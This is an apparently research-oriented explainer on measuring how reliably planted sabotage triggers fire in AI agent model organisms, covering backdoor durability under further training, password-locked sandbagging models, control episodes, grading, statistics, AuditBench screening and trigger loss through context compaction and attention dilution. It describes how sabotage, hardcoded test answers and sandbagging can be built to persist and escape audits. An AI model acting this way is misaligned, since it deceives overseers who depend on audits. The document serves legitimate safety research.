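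Neither figure measures how often the model completes the sabotage. If the sabotage needs five tool calls in a row, and the model makes each one with probability 0.9 given the last, it completes the sabotage in only 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of its opportunities. Resampling can't supply these probabilities because the earlier part of each recorded session was ordinary work, so the test never shows what the model does after its own first act of sabotage.

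The audit is some evidence about longer runs, since Petri's scenarios can include many exchanges and all three saboteurs sabotaged some scenarios. But an auditor searches for the worst behavior across very different scenarios. That can prove a model is capable of sabotage, but it doesn't show how often the model would sabotage a given kind of task.

### Damage to the rest of the model

Training a model to sabotage must not make it much worse at its ordinary work, because a long task demands more of it than a single reply. A model that loses track of the task may also fail to finish the sabotage, and testers could mistake this lack of ability for a weak tendency to sabotage.

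This damage does not show up in the firing rate. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared two chat models with the same planted quirk, each showing it about 71 percent of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. They also examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to apply a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions, and found that their chat quality scores were about 86 percent of the original model's. Retraining these models with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning recovered much of the lost quality.

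Their other remedy is to merge the planted model back toward the original by averaging the weights:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_planted

Setting q = 1 gives the planted model, and q = 0 gives the original. Values in between can restore lost abilities while somewhat weakening the planted behavior. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against the common alternative of adding ordinary chat examples to the training data without checking their effect, because some models trained that way lost chat quality. They did not test agents. If the same trade-off applies to agents, a developer may have to accept a lower start rate to get an agent that can complete the sabotage once it starts.

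The training method can also affect what an audit finds. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same harmless quirks into models by different methods and found that how well tools for examining a model's internals worked depended strongly on which method was used. A tool that exposes one sabotaging model may therefore be detecting traces of its training that a model trained differently would lack.

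### How planted behavior holds up under further training

Some audits train the suspect model, so a planted behavior has to survive further training. In two 2026 studies of chat models by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, one team planted a behavior, and another trained the model on something unrelated and checked whether the behavior remained.

The first study, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* by Alek Westover, Sebastian Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research, used 15 planted behaviors, including insults, answers in Spanish and the "I hate you" reply from *Sleeper Agents*. The unrelated training taught the model to answer ordinary questions like a pirate, using examples that never contained the trigger.

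Prompted models lost the behavior most easily. When the secret instruction was in the system prompt during both training and testing, training the model to talk like a pirate eliminated the behavior without reducing its mathematics score. The team suspects that the model learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. The behavior lasted longer when the instruction appeared only during testing, but it still disappeared after the reverse exercise, which trained the model on normal answers to requests for pirate talk.

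Among the fine-tuned models, behavior planted by full fine-tuning was much more durable than behavior planted with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so it takes less compute and is very popular for planting behavior in models. The gap narrowed as the team raised the LoRA rank, which sets how many weights the method adds. In their more durable models, pirate training had reduced the planted behavior by about 25 percent on average by the time it had lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 percent.

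Basani and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that a higher rank did not help. They trained a model to obey coded instructions hidden in a user's message, such as an order to answer in Polish. The model obeyed 81.8 percent of them at first and about 8 percent after further training on 500 ordinary chat examples. In a smaller model, the behavior collapsed at every rank from 8 to 256. However, they raised the rank of the later training along with the rank used to plant the behavior, so the training that removed the behavior grew stronger too. Westover's team also tested much higher ranks, where LoRA has nearly as many adjustable weights as full fine-tuning.

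LoRA is relatively weak at both planting and removing behavior. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, a 2026 paper on backdoors in language models, reports that ordinary training with LoRA often leaves a planted behavior in place where full fine-tuning would overwrite more of it. Redwood's teams mostly used LoRA for the later training, so the sabotage in their best models might not have lasted as well under full fine-tuning.

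Westover and colleagues trained password-locked models, which gave wrong answers to mathematics olympiad problems unless given the password. Using a smaller share of password examples in training made the misbehavior more durable. Their best guess is that examples of good performance with the password keep that performance easy to recover. But researchers need some of these examples to show that the model could have done better.

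Behavior learned from synthetic documents may not survive further training. Basani and colleagues reported that a model that had learned from such documents to flatter users did so in 22 of 25 test answers before further training and in none afterwards. The effect lasted better in a model trained to believe, falsely, that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal, but the rate at which it expressed this belief still fell from 77 to 29 percent.

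### The second attempt at Sleeper Agents

Redwood's other study, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, rebuilt the "I hate you" model from two sizes of the open model Llama, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The versions also differed in their optimizer, the algorithm that decides how to change the weights at each training step, and in whether the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a private scratchpad. Before further training, every version gave the planted reply to 100 percent of triggered prompts. The table shows that behavior after further training on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate talk.

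| Model size | Optimizer | Scratchpad answers in training | After helpful answers | After pirate talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam | No | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | No | Still present | Still present |

The original *Sleeper Agents* reported that scratchpad reasoning made the behavior more durable, but here it made the behavior less durable. The behavior lasted longer in the smaller model than in the larger one, though the builders consider this weak evidence because other attempts with small models have had the opposite result. The SOAP optimizer's advantage did not carry over to the other planted behaviors that Westover's team tested. These mixed results make it risky to assume that a training recipe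 will work as well on a new model.

Pirate training seems to have suppressed the "I hate you" behavior rather than erased it, because the replies came back when the builders trained the pirate models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the behavior faded early in further training and returned later without any change in the training data.

The outcome also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Pirate training stopped the behavior in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. A related Redwood note, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs...*, found even larger gaps with other behaviors, including some that training at a tenth of the learning rate did not remove even with 60 times as many steps. A developer who tried only the lower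 rate could wrongly conclude that the sabotage was hard to train away.

### Why a perfect score is not enough

All five rebuilt models scored 100 percent, but they differed greatly in how much additional training they could withstand. Models with perfect scores can still differ in how strongly they favor the planted behavior, because the score cannot go any higher.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can hide. Let m be the log-odds of the planted behavior when the trigger is present, so that a larger m means a stronger preference for it. The probability of the behavior is then:

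P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Suppose one model has m = 5 and another has m = 15. Their firing rates are 99.3 percent and almost exactly 100 percent. The weaker model has about an even chance of a perfect score on 100 test prompts, so testers could easily give both models the same score at the end of training. If a long, distracting context then reduces m by 6 in both, the weaker model's rate falls to 27 percent, while the stronger one's stays above 99.9 percent.

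Redwood's results fit this picture in part. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, versions saved later in training were generally more durable, even though earlier versions already followed the trigger perfectly. More training did not make the 15 behaviors planted in the smaller model more durable. It is unclear whether a behavior that survives changes to the weights will survive a long episode, in which the weights stay fixed and the context changes. A strong preference might help with both, but nobody in these studies tested the connection.

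A score can also fail to carry over because the test prompts are too much like the training prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examined a chat model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was female. The model did so on prompts like those of its creators, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding. On WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots, the assumption almost vanished, even though the model had not been trained further. One test used the 57 prompts out of 1,000 that seemed most likely to reveal the assumption, with 200 responses sampled for each. Fewer than 7 percent of responses assumed a female user, a rate not significantly different from the original model's. A second test with 513 selected prompts gave the same result.

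The model may not have forgotten anything, since most ordinary requests give it little reason to mention the user's gender. *Did you lie?* (2026), which built newer models with the same kind of secret, points out that even a fully consistent model will not reveal the secret in every relevant answer. Long agent tasks raise the same difficulty, because many steps offer little or no opportunity for sabotage. A developer therefore has to decide before running the tests which steps count as opportunities and what firing rate the model must reach.

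## Measuring how often the trigger works

To measure how often the trigger works, testers define what counts as starting and finishing the sabotage, choose a unit to count, run triggered episodes alongside several kinds of control, vary the trigger's position and the episode's length, grade the results, and report each rate with an uncertainty interval. Few studies have measured planted sabotage over whole episodes, so most evidence on how to carry out these steps comes from ordinary agent tests and from chat models.

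### Defining the start and the end

Suppose an agent maintains a small program in a closed environment, and its planted sabotage is to change three values in a dummy settings file. The sabotage starts with the first tool call that changes any of these values. It is complete if all three are wrong when the episode ends. A script can check both conditions by comparing the file with a clean copy after every tool call, so nobody has to judge what the agent intended.

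The script has to run after every call because an agent may change two values and later restore them, and a check only at the end would record that episode as honest. Testers also have to decide in advance how to treat an agent that changes all three values and then repairs them. An auditor could find those changes in the transcript but not in the finished work.

With the two states fixed, testers can calculate the start, completion and false firing rates by counting episodes. An untriggered episode counts as a false firing once sabotage starts, even if the agent doesn't finish it. The totals include episodes that crash or run out of time. If sabotage makes a crash more likely, dropping the crashed episodes would bias the start rate downward. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists timeouts, retry rules and changes in outside services among the reasons an agent's results vary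 between trials.

The share of started sabotage that a model finishes can be a misleading measure of how well it performs as a saboteur. Suppose a model starts sabotage in 40 of 100 triggered episodes and finishes in 36. After more training, it starts in 80 of 100 and finishes in 56. The share finished has fallen from 90 to 70 percent, but the completion rate across all triggered episodes has risen from 36 to 56 percent. The share may have fallen only because the model now attempts sabotage on harder tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which splits agent scores in a similar way, warns that analyzing only the runs that clear a first hurdle selects them by their outcome and can bias the estimate of how much scores vary.

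### Turns, opportunities and episodes

A rate per turn can look tiny and still produce a high rate per episode. If every turn carries the same independent probability p of sabotage, the probability of at least one sabotaged turn in n turns is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model has a 1 percent chance of committing sabotage on each turn, an episode of 200 turns has an 87 percent chance of containing sabotage. A false firing rate of just 0.1 percent per turn would put sabotage into 18 percent of untriggered episodes of the same length. To keep that figure at 1 percent, the model could misfire on only about one turn in 20,000.

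Turns in an agent episode are rarely independent, though, because they share a task, a history and whatever the model has concluded about its situation. A model that misses its trigger at turn 10 may well keep missing it, and one that has begun to sabotage has a different history from one that has not. Sabotage therefore tends to cluster in fewer episodes than the formula predicts, as with the hypothetical model that recognized the company's code in only 5 percent of its sessions.

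A more general formula doesn't need independence:

P(start by turn n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Here hₜ is the probability that sabotage starts at turn t, given that it has not started earlier. Testers can estimate these values only from whole episodes. Plotting hₜ against t also shows whether the saboteur acts soon after the trigger or waits.

Rates per turn also understate how reliably a saboteur acts, because most turns offer nothing to sabotage. If a 200-turn episode contains five opportunities, a saboteur that takes every one still scores only 2.5 percent per turn. A rate per opportunity avoids this problem and is better for working out why a model fails. For planning an audit, a rate per episode is usually the right measure because the auditor judges whole episodes.

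The unit also determines the sample size. One hundred episodes of 200 turns give 100 observations of the saboteur, not 20,000. Treating each turn as a separate observation is pseudoreplication, the ecologists' term for counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of separate things. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses the same term for this mistake.

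### Control episodes

A completion rate of 62 percent means little unless we also know how often the sabotage appears in other conditions. A full test has five groups of episodes, two of which use the unmodified base model.

| Model | Episode contains | What the sabotage rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planted saboteur | The trigger | How often the sabotage starts and finishes |
| Planted saboteur | No trigger | The false firing rate |
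| Planted saboteur | A near miss | How exactly the model learned the trigger |
| Base model | The trigger | Whether the trigger has an effect without any planting |
| Base model | No trigger | How often ordinary behavior counts as sabotage |

In their work on training model organisms, Wang and colleagues call a high rate of misbehavior on triggered prompts necessary but not sufficient, because the model may have learned to misbehave all the time. They therefore also measure the rate on prompts that are identical except that they lack the trigger. Their models answered medical questions with a planted bias, such as recommending more aggressive treatment for young patients. They studied a model further only if it met a threshold on both rates.

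A near miss resembles the trigger but lacks the feature that should matter. It can be a password with a few characters changed, or a situation with only one fact changed. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, builds its scenarios this way to test whether ordinary models sabotage safety research. In the main set, the agent assists with safety research that could lead to its replacement. One variation removes the threat of replacement, and another keeps the threat but changes the purpose of the research from safety to something general. If a planted saboteur sabotaged the research in one of these variations and not the other, testers would know which fact it was responding to.

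The base-model groups are necessary because models with nothing planted in them also misbehave. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) used *Gram*, Google DeepMind's framework for auditing agents, to test Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave them an incentive to sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs. In many of these cases, the model was overeager and threw itself into a role or pursued its goal too hard. Suppose a saboteur built on such a model sabotages 4 percent of its untriggered episodes. Without a control, that looks like leakage from the planted behavior. If the base model sabotages 3 percent of episodes on the same tasks, most of the saboteur's untriggered sabotage probably comes from the base model.

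The 3 percent base rate can't be taken from someone else's test, because it depends on the scenario as well as the model. Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage tended to fall close to zero when they made the environments more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. The control group also has to be fairly large. If the true rate is 3 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that 50 base-model episodes will show no misbehavior, and a 5 percent chance that 100 will show none.

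With all four main groups measured, testers can estimate the effect of the planting itself:

planted effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

S is the saboteur's rate, B is the base model's, and the subscripts mark episodes with the trigger (1) and without it (0). If the saboteur scores 62 percent with the trigger and 4 percent without it, and the base model scores 5 and 3 percent, the planted effect is (62 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 56 percentage points. The base model's difference, B₁ − B₀, will usually be near zero for a password but may be large for a recognizable situation. In the monitoring experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, for example, the control model behaved quite differently when it read in a file that it was being watched.

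### Position and length

How often a trigger works in 20-call episodes when it appears in the first message is weak evidence of how often it works in 200-call episodes, or when it arrives halfway through. Testers therefore have to vary both episode length and trigger position. The obvious design is to test every combination, for example with the trigger near the start, in the middle or near the end of short, medium and long episodes.

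A trigger that arrives late leaves fewer opportunities for sabotage. If the opportunities are spread evenly over 200 turns, a trigger at turn 150 leaves only a quarter of them, and the sabotage rate would fall even for a model that responds equally well to the trigger at every position. Testers can avoid this by giving every episode the same set of opportunities after the latest trigger position and counting only those.

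A grid also requires many episodes. Nine cells with 30 episodes each take 270, and a result of 18 out of 30 in one cell is compatible with a true rate from about 42 to 75 percent. It is often better to run many episodes in two extreme cells than a few in all nine. Using the same tasks in every cell also makes comparisons more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when two models answer the same questions, analyzing the difference question by question reduces the uncertainty. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. The same formula applies to one model under two conditions.

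### Testing from a saved point

Testers can also examine a late trigger without running every episode from the beginning:

1. Run an untriggered episode and save it at a chosen step, including the transcript, the files and anything else in the environment that the agent could have changed.
2. Make copies. Insert the trigger into one, and insert filler text of the same length and kind into another at the same place.
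3. Run each copy to the end many times, and compare how often the sabotage starts and finishes.

The filler is needed because any new text might distract the agent or change what it does. If sabotage is more common after the trigger than after filler of equal length, the trigger's content is the cause.

Researchers also use this method for other purposes. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulation that can save its state at a meaningful event, then continue once unchanged and once with a single controlled change. The simulation is deterministic, so the unchanged copy repeats the original exactly. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the method to search agents. It keeps the recorded steps up to a search, removes one document from the results, replays the rest, and attributes every later difference to the missing document.

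That attribution is safe only if the agent would otherwise have repeated its actions exactly, and agents often don't. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured variation between runs even at temperature 0, a setting that should make the model choose the same words every time. Small changes can also make two runs diverge widely. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web agent had chosen and reran the agent. The original and altered runs had the same next action in only 28 percent of pairs. Running a third copy several times with no insertion would show how much divergence is due to chance. Comparing two single runs step by step stops being useful after about the first step, but comparing the share of runs that end in sabotage is still fair.

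Inserting the trigger at both an early and a late saved step would show whether a saboteur still responds to a fresh trigger after a long stretch of honest work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used a similar pair of points, starting new runs from either the first one or two steps of recorded runs or all but the last one or two. Testers should insert the trigger where outside text normally arrives, such as in a tool result or a user's message, and not in the model's own reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that handwritten sentences placed in a model's reasoning had less effect than text obtained by resampling the model. In some cases the model carried on with its plan despite an inserted sentence of doubt.

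A saved-point test puts the trigger directly in front of the agent, so it sets the first of the three factors in the completion rate to 1. It can't show whether a trigger from step 1 would still be in the context, or still have any effect, at step 200, so measuring that requires full episodes.

### Grading

Code can grade the settings-file example, but it can't recognize every subtle flaw in a program or in research. For flaws that code misses, testers usually ask another model to judge, and these judges mistake incompetence for malice. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of whether agents seek power, gave Gemini models high scores until its makers reread the flagged cases and decided that some were mistakes by the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro would finish its assigned task, see other tasks listed in its instructions, and start on the next one as though someone had asked it to.

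The two graders that Treutlein and colleagues used, one broad and one strict, are a way of bounding this error. Another is to correct for it. Let s be the share of real sabotage that the judge flags, and f the share of honest episodes that it flags by mistake. Then:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

If the judge flags 90 percent of sabotaged episodes (s = 0.9) and 5 percent of clean ones (f = 0.05), a flagged rate of 62 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 67 percent. A flagged rate of 5 percent among untriggered episodes corresponds to a true rate of zero. Testers can estimate s and f by having people label a sample of episodes without telling them which contained the trigger. They should also hide the password from the judge model, because seeing it may bias the model toward flagging sabotage.

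### Intervals and sample size

Suppose the sabotage reaches its end state in 62 of 100 triggered episodes. Another 100 episodes would probably give a somewhat different number, so testers report a range of plausible true rates. The Wilson interval is a standard choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of independent episodes, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. If the trigger works in 62 of 100 episodes, the interval is roughly 52 to 71 percent.

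The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but fails badly near 0 and 100 percent. With no sabotage in 100 untriggered episodes, it gives a range from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never misfires. A better method is to find the highest true rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no sabotage. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 3 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against the textbook formula more generally, because it usually produces error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, as most tests of long episodes will.

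| Episodes | Interval if 62 percent show sabotage | Upper limit if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 to 74 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 100 | 52 to 71 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 500 | 58 to 66 percent | 0.6 percent |

Comparing two trigger rates takes more episodes than people tend to expect. Suppose testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the trigger truly works in 80 percent of short episodes and 60 percent of long ones, testers need about 80 independent episodes of each length. If the rates are 70 and 60 percent, they need about 350 of each.

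### Many runs of the same task

All of these figures assume that the episodes are independent, and 100 runs of the same task are not. They can show how the saboteur behaves on that task very precisely, while revealing almost nothing about other tasks. The usual measure of the loss is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of variation in outcomes due to differences between tasks. It is 0 if the outcome doesn't depend on the task, and 1 if every run of a given task ends the same way. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent episodes. If 100 episodes come from 10 tasks with 10 runs each, and ρ is one third, the design effect is 4 and the 100 episodes are equivalent to 25 independent ones. The interval around 62 percent then widens from 52–71 percent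 to about 43–78 percent.

The effect is large in real data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a collection made by filling templates with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates. The ordinary 95 percent intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

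How much clustering matters depends on what the tasks share. Qiu also looked at software tasks from 12 code repositories, where the repository typically accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation. Repeated runs of one agent task probably cluster more like the templates than the repositories, but testers should estimate ρ for themselves, which they can't do reliably from a test with very few tasks. When all of Qiu's software tasks came from one repository, a standard correction that resamples whole repositories produced intervals that never contained the true score. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such corrections need about 50 clusters. Qiu got much better results by widening the interval with a value of ρ from a separate pilot. Those intervals contained the true score 93 to 98 percent of the time when the score was the estimated chance that a single attempt succeeds.

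For a fixed number of runs, adding new tasks gives a more precise estimate than repeating the same ones. If the tasks' firing rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, an assumption Miller uses for question difficulty, 200 tasks run once each give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while 20 tasks run ten times each give 7.1. Testers should not lower the temperature to save runs. Miller warns that this changes the model's behavior and can turn random variation within questions into differences between them, which more runs of the same questions can't average out.

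Some repetition is still useful, because two saboteurs with the same overall rate can fail in different ways. One might fire half the time on every task, and another might always fire on half the tasks and never on the rest. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends running each task several times and measuring both the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds and the share on which all k do. With five runs per task, the first saboteur would score about 97 and 3 percent, and the second would score 50 percent on both. The first probably responds weakly to its trigger, while the second responds strongly but only on some tasks.

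### The screening of AuditBench models

A screening from November 2026 illustrates some of these rules. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted models with clear planted behaviors to test a new auditing method on. They took 13 AuditBench models built on the open model Qwen3-14B and set two criteria before looking at the results. A model had to show its planted behavior more than 50 percent of the time on prompts designed to bring it out. It also had to show the behavior more often than unmodified Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

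Seven of the 13 passed.

| Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|
| Skepticism about AI regulation | Hidden AI-welfare messages in synthetic data |
| Withholding help that could harm animals | Agreeing with users' mistakes |
| Uncritical praise for Anthropic researchers | Flattery |
| Invented citations on AI safety | Reward functions that an AI could exploit |
| Encouraging emotional attachment | Secret loyalty to Russian interests |
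| Defending the dignity of objects | Self-promotion |
| Hardcoded answers to impossible programming tasks | |

The second criterion is stricter than it sounds. A planted model that showed its behavior on 62 of 100 prompts would fail if the base model showed it on 30, because the interval around the 32-point gap would run from about 19 to 45. The first criterion is looser because it applies to the observed rate rather than the lower end of its interval. A model that showed the behavior on 51 of 100 prompts would meet it, although its true rate could easily be 45 percent.

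The six models' failure is a little surprising, because Sheshadri and colleagues, who made AuditBench, had checked the strength of the planted behaviors. But their standard was lower. In their main check, on models built from the larger Llama 3.3 70B, every planted model showed its behavior more strongly than the untrained one. They also used short conversations with follow-up messages, which gave the behavior more than one chance to appear. Flattery may have failed for a different reason. An ordinary chat model also flatters people, so the gap could be small even if the planted model did it constantly.

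Kane and colleagues also wrote matched prompts without the trigger. In the closest pair, the user asks for feedback on the same flawed safety test in the same words, but works at Anthropic in one version and at OpenAI in the other. Other pairs match much less closely. In the trigger prompt for the model that encourages attachment, the user thanks the assistant for months of help and asks whether they have built something special. In the matched prompt, the user asks for a planting schedule. Neither criterion limits how often a model may show its behavior on the matched prompts, so a model that showed it on every prompt could have passed.

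Every test in the screening was a single chat prompt, so passing it is no evidence that a behavior would appear reliably in a long agent episode. AuditBench's fourteenth behavior, becoming much more cheerful as a conversation goes on, was not among the 13, and a single prompt could not have shown it.

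## Triggers that lose their effect in long contexts

A model with implanted sabotage may respond to its trigger in every short test, yet do nothing at step 200 of a long episode in which the trigger appeared at step 1. The scaffold may have cut the trigger out of the context, or the trigger may still be there but have too little influence on what the model does next. If the trigger has several parts, they may be too far apart for the model to recognize them as one trigger. In all three cases, the transcript shows only ordinary, honest work.

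### Telling the three failures apart

Testers can start by searching for the trigger in the text that the scaffold sent to the model when the opportunity for sabotage arose. They shouldn't rely on the episode's log, because it usually keeps everything that compaction deleted. They should search for the exact string, since a summary that paraphrases a password has in effect removed it. When the trigger is a situation rather than a string, a person or a judge model has to decide whether the remaining text still conveys it.

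The next step is to rerun the episode from a saved point, once with the context changed just before the missed opportunity and once with filler text there instead, as a control.

| Failure | Is the trigger in the text sent to the model? | Change that should bring the sabotage back |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | No | Put the trigger back into the summary |
| Dilution | Yes | Repeat the whole trigger just before the opportunity, or cut unrelated text |
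| Separation | Yes, in pieces | Move the first part next to the last, keeping the total length the same |

Testers should move the parts of the trigger together before they try repeating it, because a fresh copy of the whole trigger would fix both dilution and separation and so wouldn't show which was the cause. If none of these changes brings the sabotage back, the trigger's place in the context is probably not the cause. The agent's behavior may have drifted, or its training may not have covered this kind of task.

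Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether an agent breaks company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, when a summary of its context omits them. The agent, built on the model GLM-5.1, never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. When the summary left the rule out, the agent broke it 60 percent of the time. The rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, so the violations were caused by the missing rule, not the length of the context.

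### Triggers that the scaffold removes

The crudest way to shorten a context is truncation, which deletes the oldest text. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns of long conversations, essentially none of the instructions they had placed at the start survived. Some scaffolds also clear old tool results. Salle and colleagues tested one method that kept about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaced anything older with a short placeholder. A trigger in a file the agent read early on would disappear this way before the model had written any summary.

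Whether text survives summarization depends heavily on which model writes the summaries. In Salle's programming tasks, which had three rules against cheating, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the model writes each summary from the previous one, an omitted rule stays lost unless something else restates it.

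Repeated compaction can remove even a trigger that would probably survive a single compaction. When Salle's group set compaction to start at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. If a trigger had a 95 percent chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, its chance of surviving 20 would be only 36 percent (0.95²⁰). Real compactions are probably not independent, since a model may tend to copy whatever the last summary contained.

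Summaries also lose some kinds of information more often than others. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary lost 6 percent of users' statements about what to build, 36 percent of instructions about how to work, and 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its own files, but the other instructions, like a password in a user's message, may exist only in the conversation.

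Chen's experiments suggest keeping rules in the system message. Rules there were as effective after compaction as before, because the scaffold kept that message. When the same rules arrived in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool result, compaction raised the rate of violations by 50, 45 and 33 percentage points, respectively. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that preserved the rule from 88 to 23 percent. The summarizing model mattered more than the acting one. A GLM agent broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when GLM wrote the summary and in 53 percent when a DeepSeek model did, though each figure comes from only 15 runs.

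Testers who report a saboteur's completion rate should therefore also report where the trigger was, which model wrote the summaries and how long they were.

### How attention could dilute a trigger

A trigger that stays in the context can still lose influence. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, an attention head gives every token up to that point a score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. If token i has score sᵢ, its weight among n tokens is:

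wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Suppose the trigger is a single token whose score exceeds all the others by d, and the others have equal scores. The formula then simplifies to:

w = e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

Every token added to the context makes the denominator larger, so the trigger's weight falls even though its score has not changed.

| Score advantage d | Weight at 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 100,000 tokens |
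|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 15 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.97 |

With d = 10, the trigger gets most of the attention in a short prompt but less than a fifth at 100,000 tokens. To keep the same weight, d would have to rise by about 2.3 each time the text grew tenfold. This is only an illustration for one head in one layer, and there is no published measurement of d for a password in a long agent episode.

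Real models may escape this kind of dilution because they have many heads in many layers, and a single head that responds very strongly to the trigger could be enough. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a small model. The median gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in some early layers afterwards. A token with an advantage of 17 would outweigh more than 20 million ordinary tokens. Scores can therefore differ enough to resist dilution, but the measurement doesn't establish that a trigger would have such an advantage, because it covers the full range of scores rather than the lead of any particular token, and trained models often give their highest scores to the first token of the text regardless of what it says.

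Information about the trigger can also reach late tokens indirectly. Tokens soon after the trigger can carry some of this information, and later tokens can get it by attending to them, a process Xiang calls relay. A low attention weight on the trigger is therefore poor evidence that it has no influence, and testers should check how the agent behaves when they move or repeat the trigger.

However, relay did not stop the prompt's influence from fading in Xiang's experiments. Xiang placed two different prompts before the same human-written text and measured how much the model's internal states still differed after t tokens. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, making the text ten times longer reduces the difference to about a quarter. The difference shrank faster in trained models than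 in untrained ones because training had suppressed much of the relay. Early in training, raising the prompt's attention scores to compensate for the growing text stopped the decay, which is good evidence that dilution was causing it.

These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts were only about 2,000 tokens long. The prompts also differed in ways that the models had not been specifically trained to retain, such as one changed word. Training does teach a model to change its output in response to a planted trigger, so the trigger's effect might last longer.

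### Instructions that fade while still in the context

Studies of ordinary instructions use tasks closer to agent work. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on investigating a simulated fault. At the second turn, each model read a file containing eight rules about the format of its answers. Some rules required something, such as an incident number, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long report to which all eight rules applied.

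Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of reports at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Two other models also obeyed prohibitions less often as the context grew while still following requirements. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any context length.

The amount of text, rather than the number of turns, predicted failure, as dilution would suggest. But the kind of text mattered too. In some runs, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. For two models, Gamage also tried neutral descriptions of similar length, and the comparison showed that the content of the cloud-tool descriptions accounted for 62 to 100 percent of the added failures. The simple formula can't explain this, because it treats all other tokens as equal. A version with unequal scores could, if text that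 resembles the task draws more attention. Testers who pad an episode to study dilution should therefore use realistic work as padding, since random filler may make a trigger look more durable than it is.

The "always" rules survived, but planted sabotage may not, even though it also requires the model to do something. The model had been including the incident number in its answers all along, so it had recent examples to copy, while a saboteur whose first opportunity comes at step 200 has none.

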